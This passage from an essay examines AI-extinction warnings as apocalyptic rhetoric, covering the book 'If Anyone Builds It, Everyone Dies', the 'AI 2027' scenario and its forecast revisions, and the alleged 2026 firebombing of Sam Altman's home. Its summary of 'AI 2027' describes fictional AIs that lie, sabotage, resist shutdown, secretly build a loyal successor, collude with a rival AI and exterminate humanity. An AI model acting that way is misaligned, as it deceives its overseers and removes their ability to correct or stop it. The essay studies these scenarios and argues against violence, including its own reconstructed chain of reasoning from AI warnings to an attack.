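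Some sympathetic readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept its argument but not its certainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the thesis except that he would put "probably" before "dies". A reviewer at the blog *I'd Rather Be Writing* enjoyed the book but found its absolute statements off-putting.

In the book, the AI's makers train it to perform well, and it ends up with preferences that nobody chose and in which people do not matter. Yudkowsky has long explained the danger by saying that such an AI would neither love nor hate you, but could find another use for your atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares blame ignorance, whereas Miller's contemporaries could blame the devil for the state of the world. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they describe AI development as closer to alchemy than to science. An alchemist can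 be sincere and clever without understanding what is happening in the flask, which makes him a good example of Burke's person who is mistaken rather than vicious.

The word "anyone" also makes a scapegoat useless. If any group can cause the catastrophe, getting rid of one company or executive would not prevent it, because a competitor could finish the work.

The same word implies that the catastrophe is hard for readers to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on an international halt, put the most powerful computer chips under inspection and enforce the ban everywhere, because even a hundred countries that stopped would not be safe if one more refused. Readers can write to their representatives or join a march, but these acts help only if they contribute to an agreement among rival states. The climate experiments suggest that people act when they believe action can work.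 They have less reason to believe this about a worldwide treaty than about a local campaign, though the nuclear powers have so far avoided a war that many people once thought inevitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim less about timing than most prophets do. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think the future of AI is mostly hard to predict, but that it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Similarly, almost anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, though nobody can predict the moves. Because the prediction has no date, it cannot fail on a particular day as Miller's did. It is also hard to confirm in time, since on their account people may not survive a first mistake. Critics can still test the steps that lead to the prediction, for instance by checking whether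 trained systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is comic up to the moment when someone builds a superintelligent AI, because until then people are making a mistake they can correct. It is tragic from then on, because nothing they do matters. A reviewer who calls the book fatalistic overlooks the chance to correct the mistake, while one who calls it a hopeful appeal for a treaty overlooks its claim that this chance ends once the AI exists.

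*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests its claim to authority mostly on argument. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares runs an AI company, and readers have to judge a chain of reasons and analogies about a machine that does not exist. Lawfare's reviewer discusses some of these reasons, including the point that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. Yudkowsky also presents himself as someone willing to sound foolish. He told Albergotti that some readers might be turned off, but that someone "has to say what's actually happening". Prophets have long taken this stance, and ridicule is a common response to it. In *The New York Times*, according to an encyclopedia entry on the book, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and said that reading it was like being stuck with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari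 found its conclusions hard to swallow but urged anyone who cares about the future to read the arguments. Marche's comparison fits the prediction that opponents will attack the speaker's standing. It also has the effect Blumenberg feared, because readers who take the book for a cult's manual have no reason to look for the faulty step in its argument.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he began as a teenager in 1996, he argued that humanity's one responsibility was to create something smarter than itself, which could then deal with the remaining problems. In 2000 he co-founded the organization that became MIRI to build one. Within a few years he had concluded that intelligence does not by itself produce good values, and that designers would first have to learn how to give a machine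 the right goals. MIRI then worked on that problem for most of two decades.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". On April 1, 2022, he posted an essay announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Because it was April Fools' Day, readers had to work out whether he meant it. A colleague later explained that only the title and the last answer were jokes.

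In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish reduces the essay to three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The second is that people should maximize the log odds of survival, and the third is that they should do so by thinking of themselves as helping humanity die with dignity.

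The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a survival chance of *p* gives odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Every doubling of the odds adds the same amount to their logarithm, the log odds. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent also roughly doubles them. The two improvements are about equal in log odds, although humanity would still almost certainly die after the second. Yudkowsky's readers could thus do something worthwhile even if they expected to lose.

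The abolitionists Kevin Burton studied were in a similar position, since they could not move Miller's date but could choose what to be doing when it came. Ladish accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the third, because dying with dignity sounds "demotivating and depressing" to him. He prefers a term from card games, the "out", which is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player with only one out should play as though it will come. The two men recommend much the same work but frame it differently.

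Readers of the essay disagreed in the same way. One commented that it had finally convinced him to work on alignment, while others expected it to discourage people. Another said a brother refused to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist leading something like a cult. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the same tragic text can draw some people into alignment work and repel others.

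The order of events fits O'Leary's claim that reformers turn to the tragic frame when reform fails. Yudkowsky started with a project to fix the world, watched it stall, and then described the ending as nearly settled. But he took up politics, unlike the reformers who joined Miller after giving up on it. In March 2023, days after an open letter asked for a six-month pause, he wrote in *Time* that six months was too little and that governments should shut down large AI training runs everywhere. The book makes the same demand at greater length. His failed project was a research program, and he seems to have concluded that politics was the remaining option, just when ChatGPT had made the public willing to listen.

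Yudkowsky's pessimism also has a simpler explanation. AI was improving quickly and alignment research was not, so someone whose own reform had not failed might have drawn the same conclusion. Paul Christiano's case supports this. He helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, which AI companies then adopted, so his research did not fail as MIRI's did. Yet *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. O'Leary's claim may help explain Yudkowsky's talk of dignity, but alarm about AI does not seem to require a failed reform.

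### A forecast in the form of a story

Unlike *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025) tries to predict the sequence of events as well as the outcome. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard. Their colleagues included Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the scenario forward one period at a time, then discarded it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people.

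The plot of AI 2027 depends on a feedback loop. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to speed up AI research, which produces a better AI, which speeds up the research further. The scenario gives a figure for how much the AI speeds up research at each stage.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has | Speed of its research on algorithms, compared with humans working without AI |
|---|---|---|
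| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | A workforce of Agent-3 copies that does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

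OpenBrain, working at 50 times the normal speed, makes about a year of progress every week. The chapters also give the reader a feeling of acceleration, because the early ones cover several months each and most of those for 2027 cover a single month.

Agent-4 is as indifferent as the machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. It ends up wanting to do research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it cares about human preferences about as much as people care about the preferences of insects. It secretly begins designing a successor that will be loyal to it, not the company. Weaker AIs notice signs of sabotage, and worried researchers ask the company to stop using Agent-4. But OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October 2027 somebody leaks the researchers'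 memo to *The New York Times*, the public is furious, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do.

In the ending the team wrote first, OpenBrain keeps racing. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which charms officials, gains control of more and more government work, and brings prosperity. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance to control their future, though hardly anyone notices. American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a deal between themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. *AI 2027* says that Earth's civilization has a glorious future ahead, "but not with us".

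In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down. It then trains a less capable model that has to reason in plain English, so that people can read its plans. OpenBrain goes on to build a series of safer systems, the last of which is a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. The ending is happy for most people, with cures for many diseases and settlements across the solar system, but a very small group controls the AIs.

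Nearly everyone in AI 2027 has an understandable reason for what they do. The executives and the White House fear losing to China. A few members of the committee daydream about seizing power, but this does not cause the extinction. By Burke's test of blame, the story is mostly comic, because frightened and competitive people make a mistake that others in their position might make.

The race ending is tragic in a more traditional way, because the reader knows what the characters do not. By 2028, people in the AI safety community are "the butt of jokes", like other failed prophets, because the disasters they kept predicting have not come. This detail is cleverly persuasive. A reader who laughs at such people is behaving like a character in the story, and each month without a disaster can be taken as a sign that the AI is biding its time. A careful reader should be suspicious of an argument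 that so easily turns contrary evidence into support. This problem affects only the scenario's later years, though, and the team made dozens of checkable predictions about the earlier ones.

Thelot likens the superintelligence in plots like this one to the Antichrist, a deceiver who seems benevolent while gathering power, and the alignment problem to a theodicy. Agent-5, with its false peace, fits the comparison well. In the text, however, the AI deceives people because they would shut it down if they could see its aims. Without a reference to Revelation in the text, a critic following Jones's rule could only point out the resemblance.

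In AI 2027, a leak and public anger precede both endings. The anger helps produce the vote for a slowdown in one ending, but does not prevent the race in the other. Protesters can apply pressure, but a group of ten people makes the decision. The team wrote the hopeful ending second, as the most likely route from the same starting point to a world that humans still control, and warned that it was not a recommendation. One admirer of the scenario thought the hopeful ending depended on a series of wildly optimistic miracles.

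The team gave its recommendation in July 2026 in a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verifiable deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that Kokotajlo wanted companies to be open about everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that outsiders could check their work.

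O'Leary would expect people who had gained influence to make this turn toward an open future, and the team had gained some by then. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. But the team had already promised policy recommendations in the original text, before it had those readers, so influence can hardly be the whole explanation.

### Checking the arithmetic

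Miller published his calculation and invited people to find errors in it. Kokotajlo's team similarly put their forecasting models online, asked readers to argue with them, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

One of the main calculations in AI 2027 starts from work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If AI could manage one-hour tasks in the spring of 2025, it would need 11 more doublings to reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. At four months each, those doublings would take until the end of 2028. For AI to do years of work by March 2027, as in the scenario, the doublings have to keep getting faster. A reader can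 find this assumption with simple arithmetic, and the result depends on it much as Miller's depended on reading a day as a year.

Outside critics examined the model, and the team conceded several points. *AI 2027* now carries dated notes, one about a mistake in a graph and another about corrections that moved the middle estimate back by a year and a half. Miller's colleagues also answered their critics in print, but did not publish a running list of their own errors.

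The larger difference is in what the date means. The year 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, rather than their median, the date by which they thought the chance had reached 50 percent. The two can differ, as in an invented forecast that gives 5 percent to 2026, 18 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029, 9 percent to 2030, and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and there is an 82 percent chance that AI will not reach human level in 2027.

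AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of the medians. (AI Futures Project is the team's organization, and the milestone is AI that surpasses top human experts at almost every task.)

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (by December) | 2050 |
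| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo made his biggest revisions before the public was paying attention, bringing his median forward by about 40 years between 2018 and the end of 2020. At publication, neither man's median was 2027, but the team did not say so prominently until it added a clarification to the foreword in November 2025, more than seven months later. One of the original notes called the pace of events in 2027 "roughly our median guess", which many people would take to refer to the date.

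### Whether odds protect a forecaster

In December 2025 the team replaced its model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Newspapers reported this as a postponed doomsday. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the predicted date for autonomous AI coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new forecast did not include a guess about when AI might destroy humanity. The team objected that reporters had compared the mode of the old forecast with the median of the new one, and that it had never been confident about 2027.

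The protest was correct, but the people making it had put 2027 in their title, and many more readers see a title than a probability distribution. Interviewers also helped create the impression of a firm date. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, presented Kokotajlo as a prophet, and people expect prophets to give dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), members of the AI 2027 team, also compared the scenario's first year with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

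Then the forecast dates began to move closer again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly. The large change came on November 10, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

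Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarizes in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace of progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier rate. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put this part of the story five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

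Anyone can repeat this sum, but few people can check the numbers in it. Miller's readers could check his against their own Bibles. METR worked from Anthropic's internal data, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for one important step, the conclusion that a change in the growth of computing power does not explain the speed-up. The 80 percent figure is a guess, as METR said. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up could have been a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be little speed-up to explain. Readers of the November update therefore have to trust METR and Anthropic, much as readers of the 2023 statement had to trust its signatories.

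Publishing odds protects a forecaster from only some kinds of failure. Someone who gives an event an 18 percent chance has not made a mistake if it does not happen, but an outcome the forecaster thought very unlikely is still evidence against the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one that METR's figures implied. Either something very unlikely had happened or the model was wrong, and the team wrote that the model was wrong. After October 22, 1844, one group of Millerites, the forerunners of the Seventh-day Adventists, kept their date by saying that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could look for it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead changed the date of an event that people will be able to observe.

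They had also moved their dates in both directions. A group that only wanted vindication would have had little reason to admit in 2025 that events were moving slower than predicted and push its forecast into the 2030s. Still, the November update came five days after the METR report and warned that it had been written in a hurry and might contain errors. Others moved their forecasts in the same direction that month, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. But Mowshowitz presents these changes as reactions to the same report, so they are not independent confirmation, and he also found many skeptics.

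Odds seem to protect a forecaster's reputation among people who read them. Outsiders mostly hear a year, but the damage to Kokotajlo's team among them in January 2026 amounted to some mocking headlines, and Axios still covered the next scenario in July. The end of 2027 will be a harder test, especially since the team subtitled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but the same post calls for a pause. If companies pause, the prediction will fail because people listened to it, and critics may well count that as another missed date.

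### Destruction and salvation by the same machine

The science writer Adam Becker thinks that warnings like these support the industry they attack. In an *Atlantic* essay quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem. He places Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the same "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that technology executives preach. Both groups believe that a machine of almost unlimited power is coming and that everything depends on what it does.

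*AI 2027* fits Becker's argument well. In both endings superintelligence cures most diseases and abolishes poverty, but people survive to enjoy the results only in the slowdown ending, which closes as "a new age dawns". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits less well, because Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence. Their thesis does leave room for building it later with better techniques and understanding, though, and Yudkowsky's early essays openly promised salvation.

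Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that a shared belief does not create a shared interest. A doctor who warns that a drug can kill agrees with its manufacturer that the drug is powerful, but still wants it off the shelves. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would end the business of every company trying to build superintelligence. They could add that Becker's argument does not refute theirs, since superintelligence may be dangerous whoever profits from the warning.

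Becker's claim is stronger as a claim about effects. In his Religion News Service essay, the scholar of religion Russell Johnson argues that visions of an all-powerful AI lead some people to try to control it themselves, so that it ends up in the right hands. There is some evidence of this. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had helped DeepMind find funding. But those effects came from earlier writings, some of them hopeful. Nobody has shown that the book has drawn money or talent into AI, and its demand for a halt gives investors little reason to fund AI development.

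Johnson compares Yudkowsky to Jonah, whose prophecy of destruction only made his listeners more devoted. But the people of Nineveh became devoted to the God who had threatened them, and they saved the city by giving up their evil ways. If AI companies responded to a warning in that way, they would stop building what they had been warned about.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the programmer Alex Wennerberg makes a different objection, close to Berger's complaint that O'Leary neglected desire. He accepts that the forecasters are sincere and asks why so few people believe them. One of his answers is their tone. Most people who expected a real chance of extinction next year would be frantic, he writes, but AI safety researchers publish charts and call the prospect a "very bad position". His other answer is that they secretly enjoy the prospect. As evidence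 he points to *AI 2040*, in which people await superintelligence at a champagne party for the end of the world. The same site gives only a few short paragraphs to a plan to shut down AI development, after which life goes on much as before.

The lengths do differ, but for an innocent reason: the team thinks a shutdown is unrealistic, and forecasters have little to describe in an uneventful future. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for something close to that future. As for the tone, Phoenix reports that Kokotajlo shared the new forecast on X on November 11, the day Wennerberg published his essay, and wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

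## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Wennerberg wrote that he could not see why people who expect extinction stay so calm. Seven months before he published this, a young man who had apparently called extinction nearly certain allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Under Burke's theory, we would expect such attacks from people who hear warnings that offer a scapegoat. If the theory is right, the young man should name a scapegoat in his writings, and warnings without a scapegoat should be less likely to lead to violence.

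### The charges

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home on April 10, 2026. It burned the top of a gate and injured nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses.

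Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state ones, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. A judge then refused to release him, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on July 8 that his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was set for August 19. No court had yet ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege.

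The defense and prosecution disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her as seeing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Prosecutors also say he spent weeks getting a gun, ammunition and kerosene and arranging the drive from Texas. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person can plan carefully while acting on a delusion.

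It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

### "A few insecure men at the top"

A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name published six long posts between January and March. The FBI said in April that it still had work to do on this material. One post, *AI Existential Risk*, argued that many current models would kill people to preserve themselves, that almost any goal a future model developed would differ from what humans want, and that people would probably be unable to control an "intelligence explosion". It concluded that AI was "nearly certain" to cause human extinction. Apart from its confidence, this is a rough version of the argument many AI researchers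 make. The writer also asked why developers ignored the danger, but said he didn't know and that it didn't matter.

The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reprints parts of another post, "A Eulogy for Man", in which he did assign blame. He asks why people would knowingly build something more advanced than themselves, and answers that "we're doing it anyway; because a few insecure men at the top decided so". He starts with something "we" are doing and then blames a few men for it, which is the transfer of guilt that Burke described. He then praises the Warrior, who is willing to kill as well as die for his ideas, and asks readers to follow the Warrior's spirit.

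The alleged document adds the last part of the scapegoat pattern, in which removing the culprits is the cure. But prosecutors say it closed with a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a sign "from the divine to redeem yourself". This fits the pattern badly, because the writer apparently thought Altman could still change.

The technology investor Garry Tan writes in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026) that Moreno-Gama recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a PauseAI forum four months before the attack. The book's title doesn't support a list of targets, since "anyone" singles out no one in particular. If the allegations are true, he accepted the book's prediction of human extinction but chose for himself whom to blame.

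### Who blamed whom

The suspect had used the public server on the chat service Discord run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack "unequivocally" and said he had posted 34 messages in about two years and had joined no campaigns or events. It also said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The Decoder reports that a moderator warned him after he wrote in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act".

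Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, also condemned the violence. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports the group's account that the suspect had visited its online forum several months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group told him yes, and he stopped posting. Moderators in both groups evidently discouraged talk of violence, but they could not see what he did afterward.

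Tan calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI "member" with six "community roles", and says that moderators deleted someone else's post complaining about violent language. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. Both could be right about the roles, because a Discord "role" can be just a label on a user's account, which would not show that he did any work for PauseAI.

Other supporters of the industry blamed the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. ("Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely.) In a post that NonZero Newsletter reprints, Krishnan also called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book title, which he misquoted.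 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some ideas about AI "do have consequences" once people make them public. These reactions bear out the prediction that opponents will present the people giving the warning as the real danger.

Lehane's colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected, writing that it was bad for public debate to lump all AI critics together as "doomers". Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe softened this after reading Lehane's full remarks and said Lehane had been clear that people had legitimate questions.

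Altman first connected the attack to a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker*, which he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he wrote that fear of AI was justified, but also that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that Altman had helped escalate the rhetoric. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The column's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asks what it would mean to calm down about such a threat if it is real.

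### Jordyn Abrams's argument

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a general case against this kind of language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who think the end is near become more willing to take risks, and so more willing to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. They may also feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She sees this in the Islamic State, in white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and in Ted Kaczynski, who spent nearly 20 years bombing people to bring down modern technology. She concludes that AI leaders should be open about risks but base what they say on "facts and not fear".

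The mechanism is plausible, because almost any harm done to prevent everyone's death can seem small to a person who believes that everyone will die. But all of Abrams's examples are violent, so they don't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Measuring that would require comparing people who hold such beliefs with people who don't.

Her essay contains half of that comparison, a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Suppose researchers studied 100 people who had committed political violence. If 40 of them held this belief, it would be about as common among them as in the rest of the country. If 80 did, believers would be six times as likely as other people to commit such violence, because 80 attackers came from 40 percent of the population and only 20 from the other 60 percent. Even then, hardly any believers would be violent,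 since 40 percent of American adults is about 100 million people. But in an audience that large, a small increase in a tiny risk could mean several more attacks.

Historians have found both peaceful and violent apocalyptic movements. Norman Cohn wrote about medieval sects that turned to violence. The Millerites in Burton's database petitioned Congress and were usually the targets when mobs attacked. The difference may be partly due to what believers thought they had to do. Miller's followers expected God to remove evil, so they had no reason to do it themselves. Someone who thinks that a few executives are bringing about the end, and that no God will intervene, lacks that reason for restraint. Belief in the biblical end times is therefore a poor guide to how fear of AI affects people.

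The audience for warnings about AI is also large. Most Americans in Rethink Priorities' survey endorsed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, though agreeing with it requires far less alarm than Moreno-Gama apparently felt. Only a few people who feared extinction are known to have committed or threatened violence. Besides Moreno-Gama, Abrams names the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to favor violence as a way to stop AI. Goldman describes Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI, who allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and in November 2025 callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices.

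People also attack others over AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. A few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor who had backed a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". Police gave no motive, but residents who oppose such projects usually complain about noise and electricity bills. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centers. Warnings about AI also cannot explain a more general trend described by the political scientist Robert Pape, in which a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs.

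### Whether the warnings caused the attack

Krishnan and Tan conflated three claims: that the warnings caused the attack, that they supplied a justification for it, and that the people who gave the warnings are responsible for it. Each can be true without the others. For example, a newspaper's accurate report about an embezzler might lead a reader to assault him, but it would not justify the assault or make the reporter responsible for it.

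The claim that the warnings caused the attack means that it would not have happened without them. They very probably affected the attacker's choice of target, since a man who had never heard that AI might kill everyone would have had little reason to carry a list of AI executives. It is much harder to say whether he would have harmed anyone without the warnings.

He could also follow the example of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of a health insurance company in a case unrelated to AI. Duffy reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" online with the hosts of a podcast about AI. After the firebombing, one person on X called the two men "heroes".

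If the defense is right about his illness, it might have made him take an ordinary warning as a personal command, or drawn him to talk of extinction in the first place. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, makes a similar point about PauseAI. Nobody knows how far PauseAI's language influenced the suspect and how far his existing feelings led him to seek out the server. Medical evidence and his private messages might help a court answer this, but the answer would apply only to him.

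### How a warning becomes a justification

It is easier to examine what the warnings contributed to his reasoning. To get from a warning about AI to a firebomb, a person has to accept something like this:

1. If AI companies continue, AI will almost certainly kill everyone.
2. A few identifiable people are to blame.
3. Killing those people would prevent the catastrophe, or at least delay it.
4. Nothing less violent would work.
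5. It is right to kill a few people in order to save everyone.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes only a version of the opening claim. It counts against the idea that killing a few people would help, and its proposed treaty is based on the assumption that governments can stop AI development. Moreno-Gama seems to have been readier than most people to accept the moral claim. Tan quotes a memoir Moreno-Gama wrote for a college English class, in which he called himself a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results.

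Tan reports that the campaign group Stop AI once described its protests as an effort to slow down OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". The group rejects violence, but most people think it is permissible to use force against someone who is attempting murder, so a listener who takes the phrase literally already has most of a case for self-defense. The phrase is the episode's strongest support for Burke's worry about villains, because a listener may feel entitled to use force after hearing the word "murder", even though the word adds nothing to the prediction about AI.

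Tan objects that Yudkowsky opposes violence only for strategic reasons. When asked why he did not attack data centers himself, Yudkowsky replied that nobody who read about such an attack in the news would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan notes that Yudkowsky did not say violence is wrong. Mowshowitz answers that people who warn about AI stress the practical argument against violence because it is less obvious than the moral one, which nearly everybody already accepts. Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to someone who thinks an attack would help. But it might not dissuade someone who believes he has found a more effective attack, so it is safer to give both the practical and the moral reasons.

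Tan also cites Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centers. Mowshowitz considers it dishonest to treat a call for government enforcement as a threat of private violence. He is right that the two differ, since governments can debate a treaty, announce its terms and give a country the chance to comply. Still, the proposal implies that stopping AI could be worth some deaths, and a careless reader might apply that reasoning to his own actions.

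The belief that sincerity requires violence also pushes people toward violence. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama says that its author had to "lead by example" to show he was "fully sincere". Some people who mock the warnings share this belief. Mowshowitz collects posts that call those who fear extinction cowards or frauds because they won't bomb anything. One tells them to "have the courage of your convictions". But people can prove their sincerity without hurting anybody, as Coxon did at great cost by giving up shares. Someone who fears extinction can also consistently refuse to throw a firebomb if he believes it would save no one.

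### Who is responsible

Speakers' responsibility for an act depends on what they asked people to do, what they could foresee and what precautions they took, as well as whether they contributed to it. If contributing were enough, *The New Yorker* would share the blame whenever a reader angered by a profile attacked its subject.

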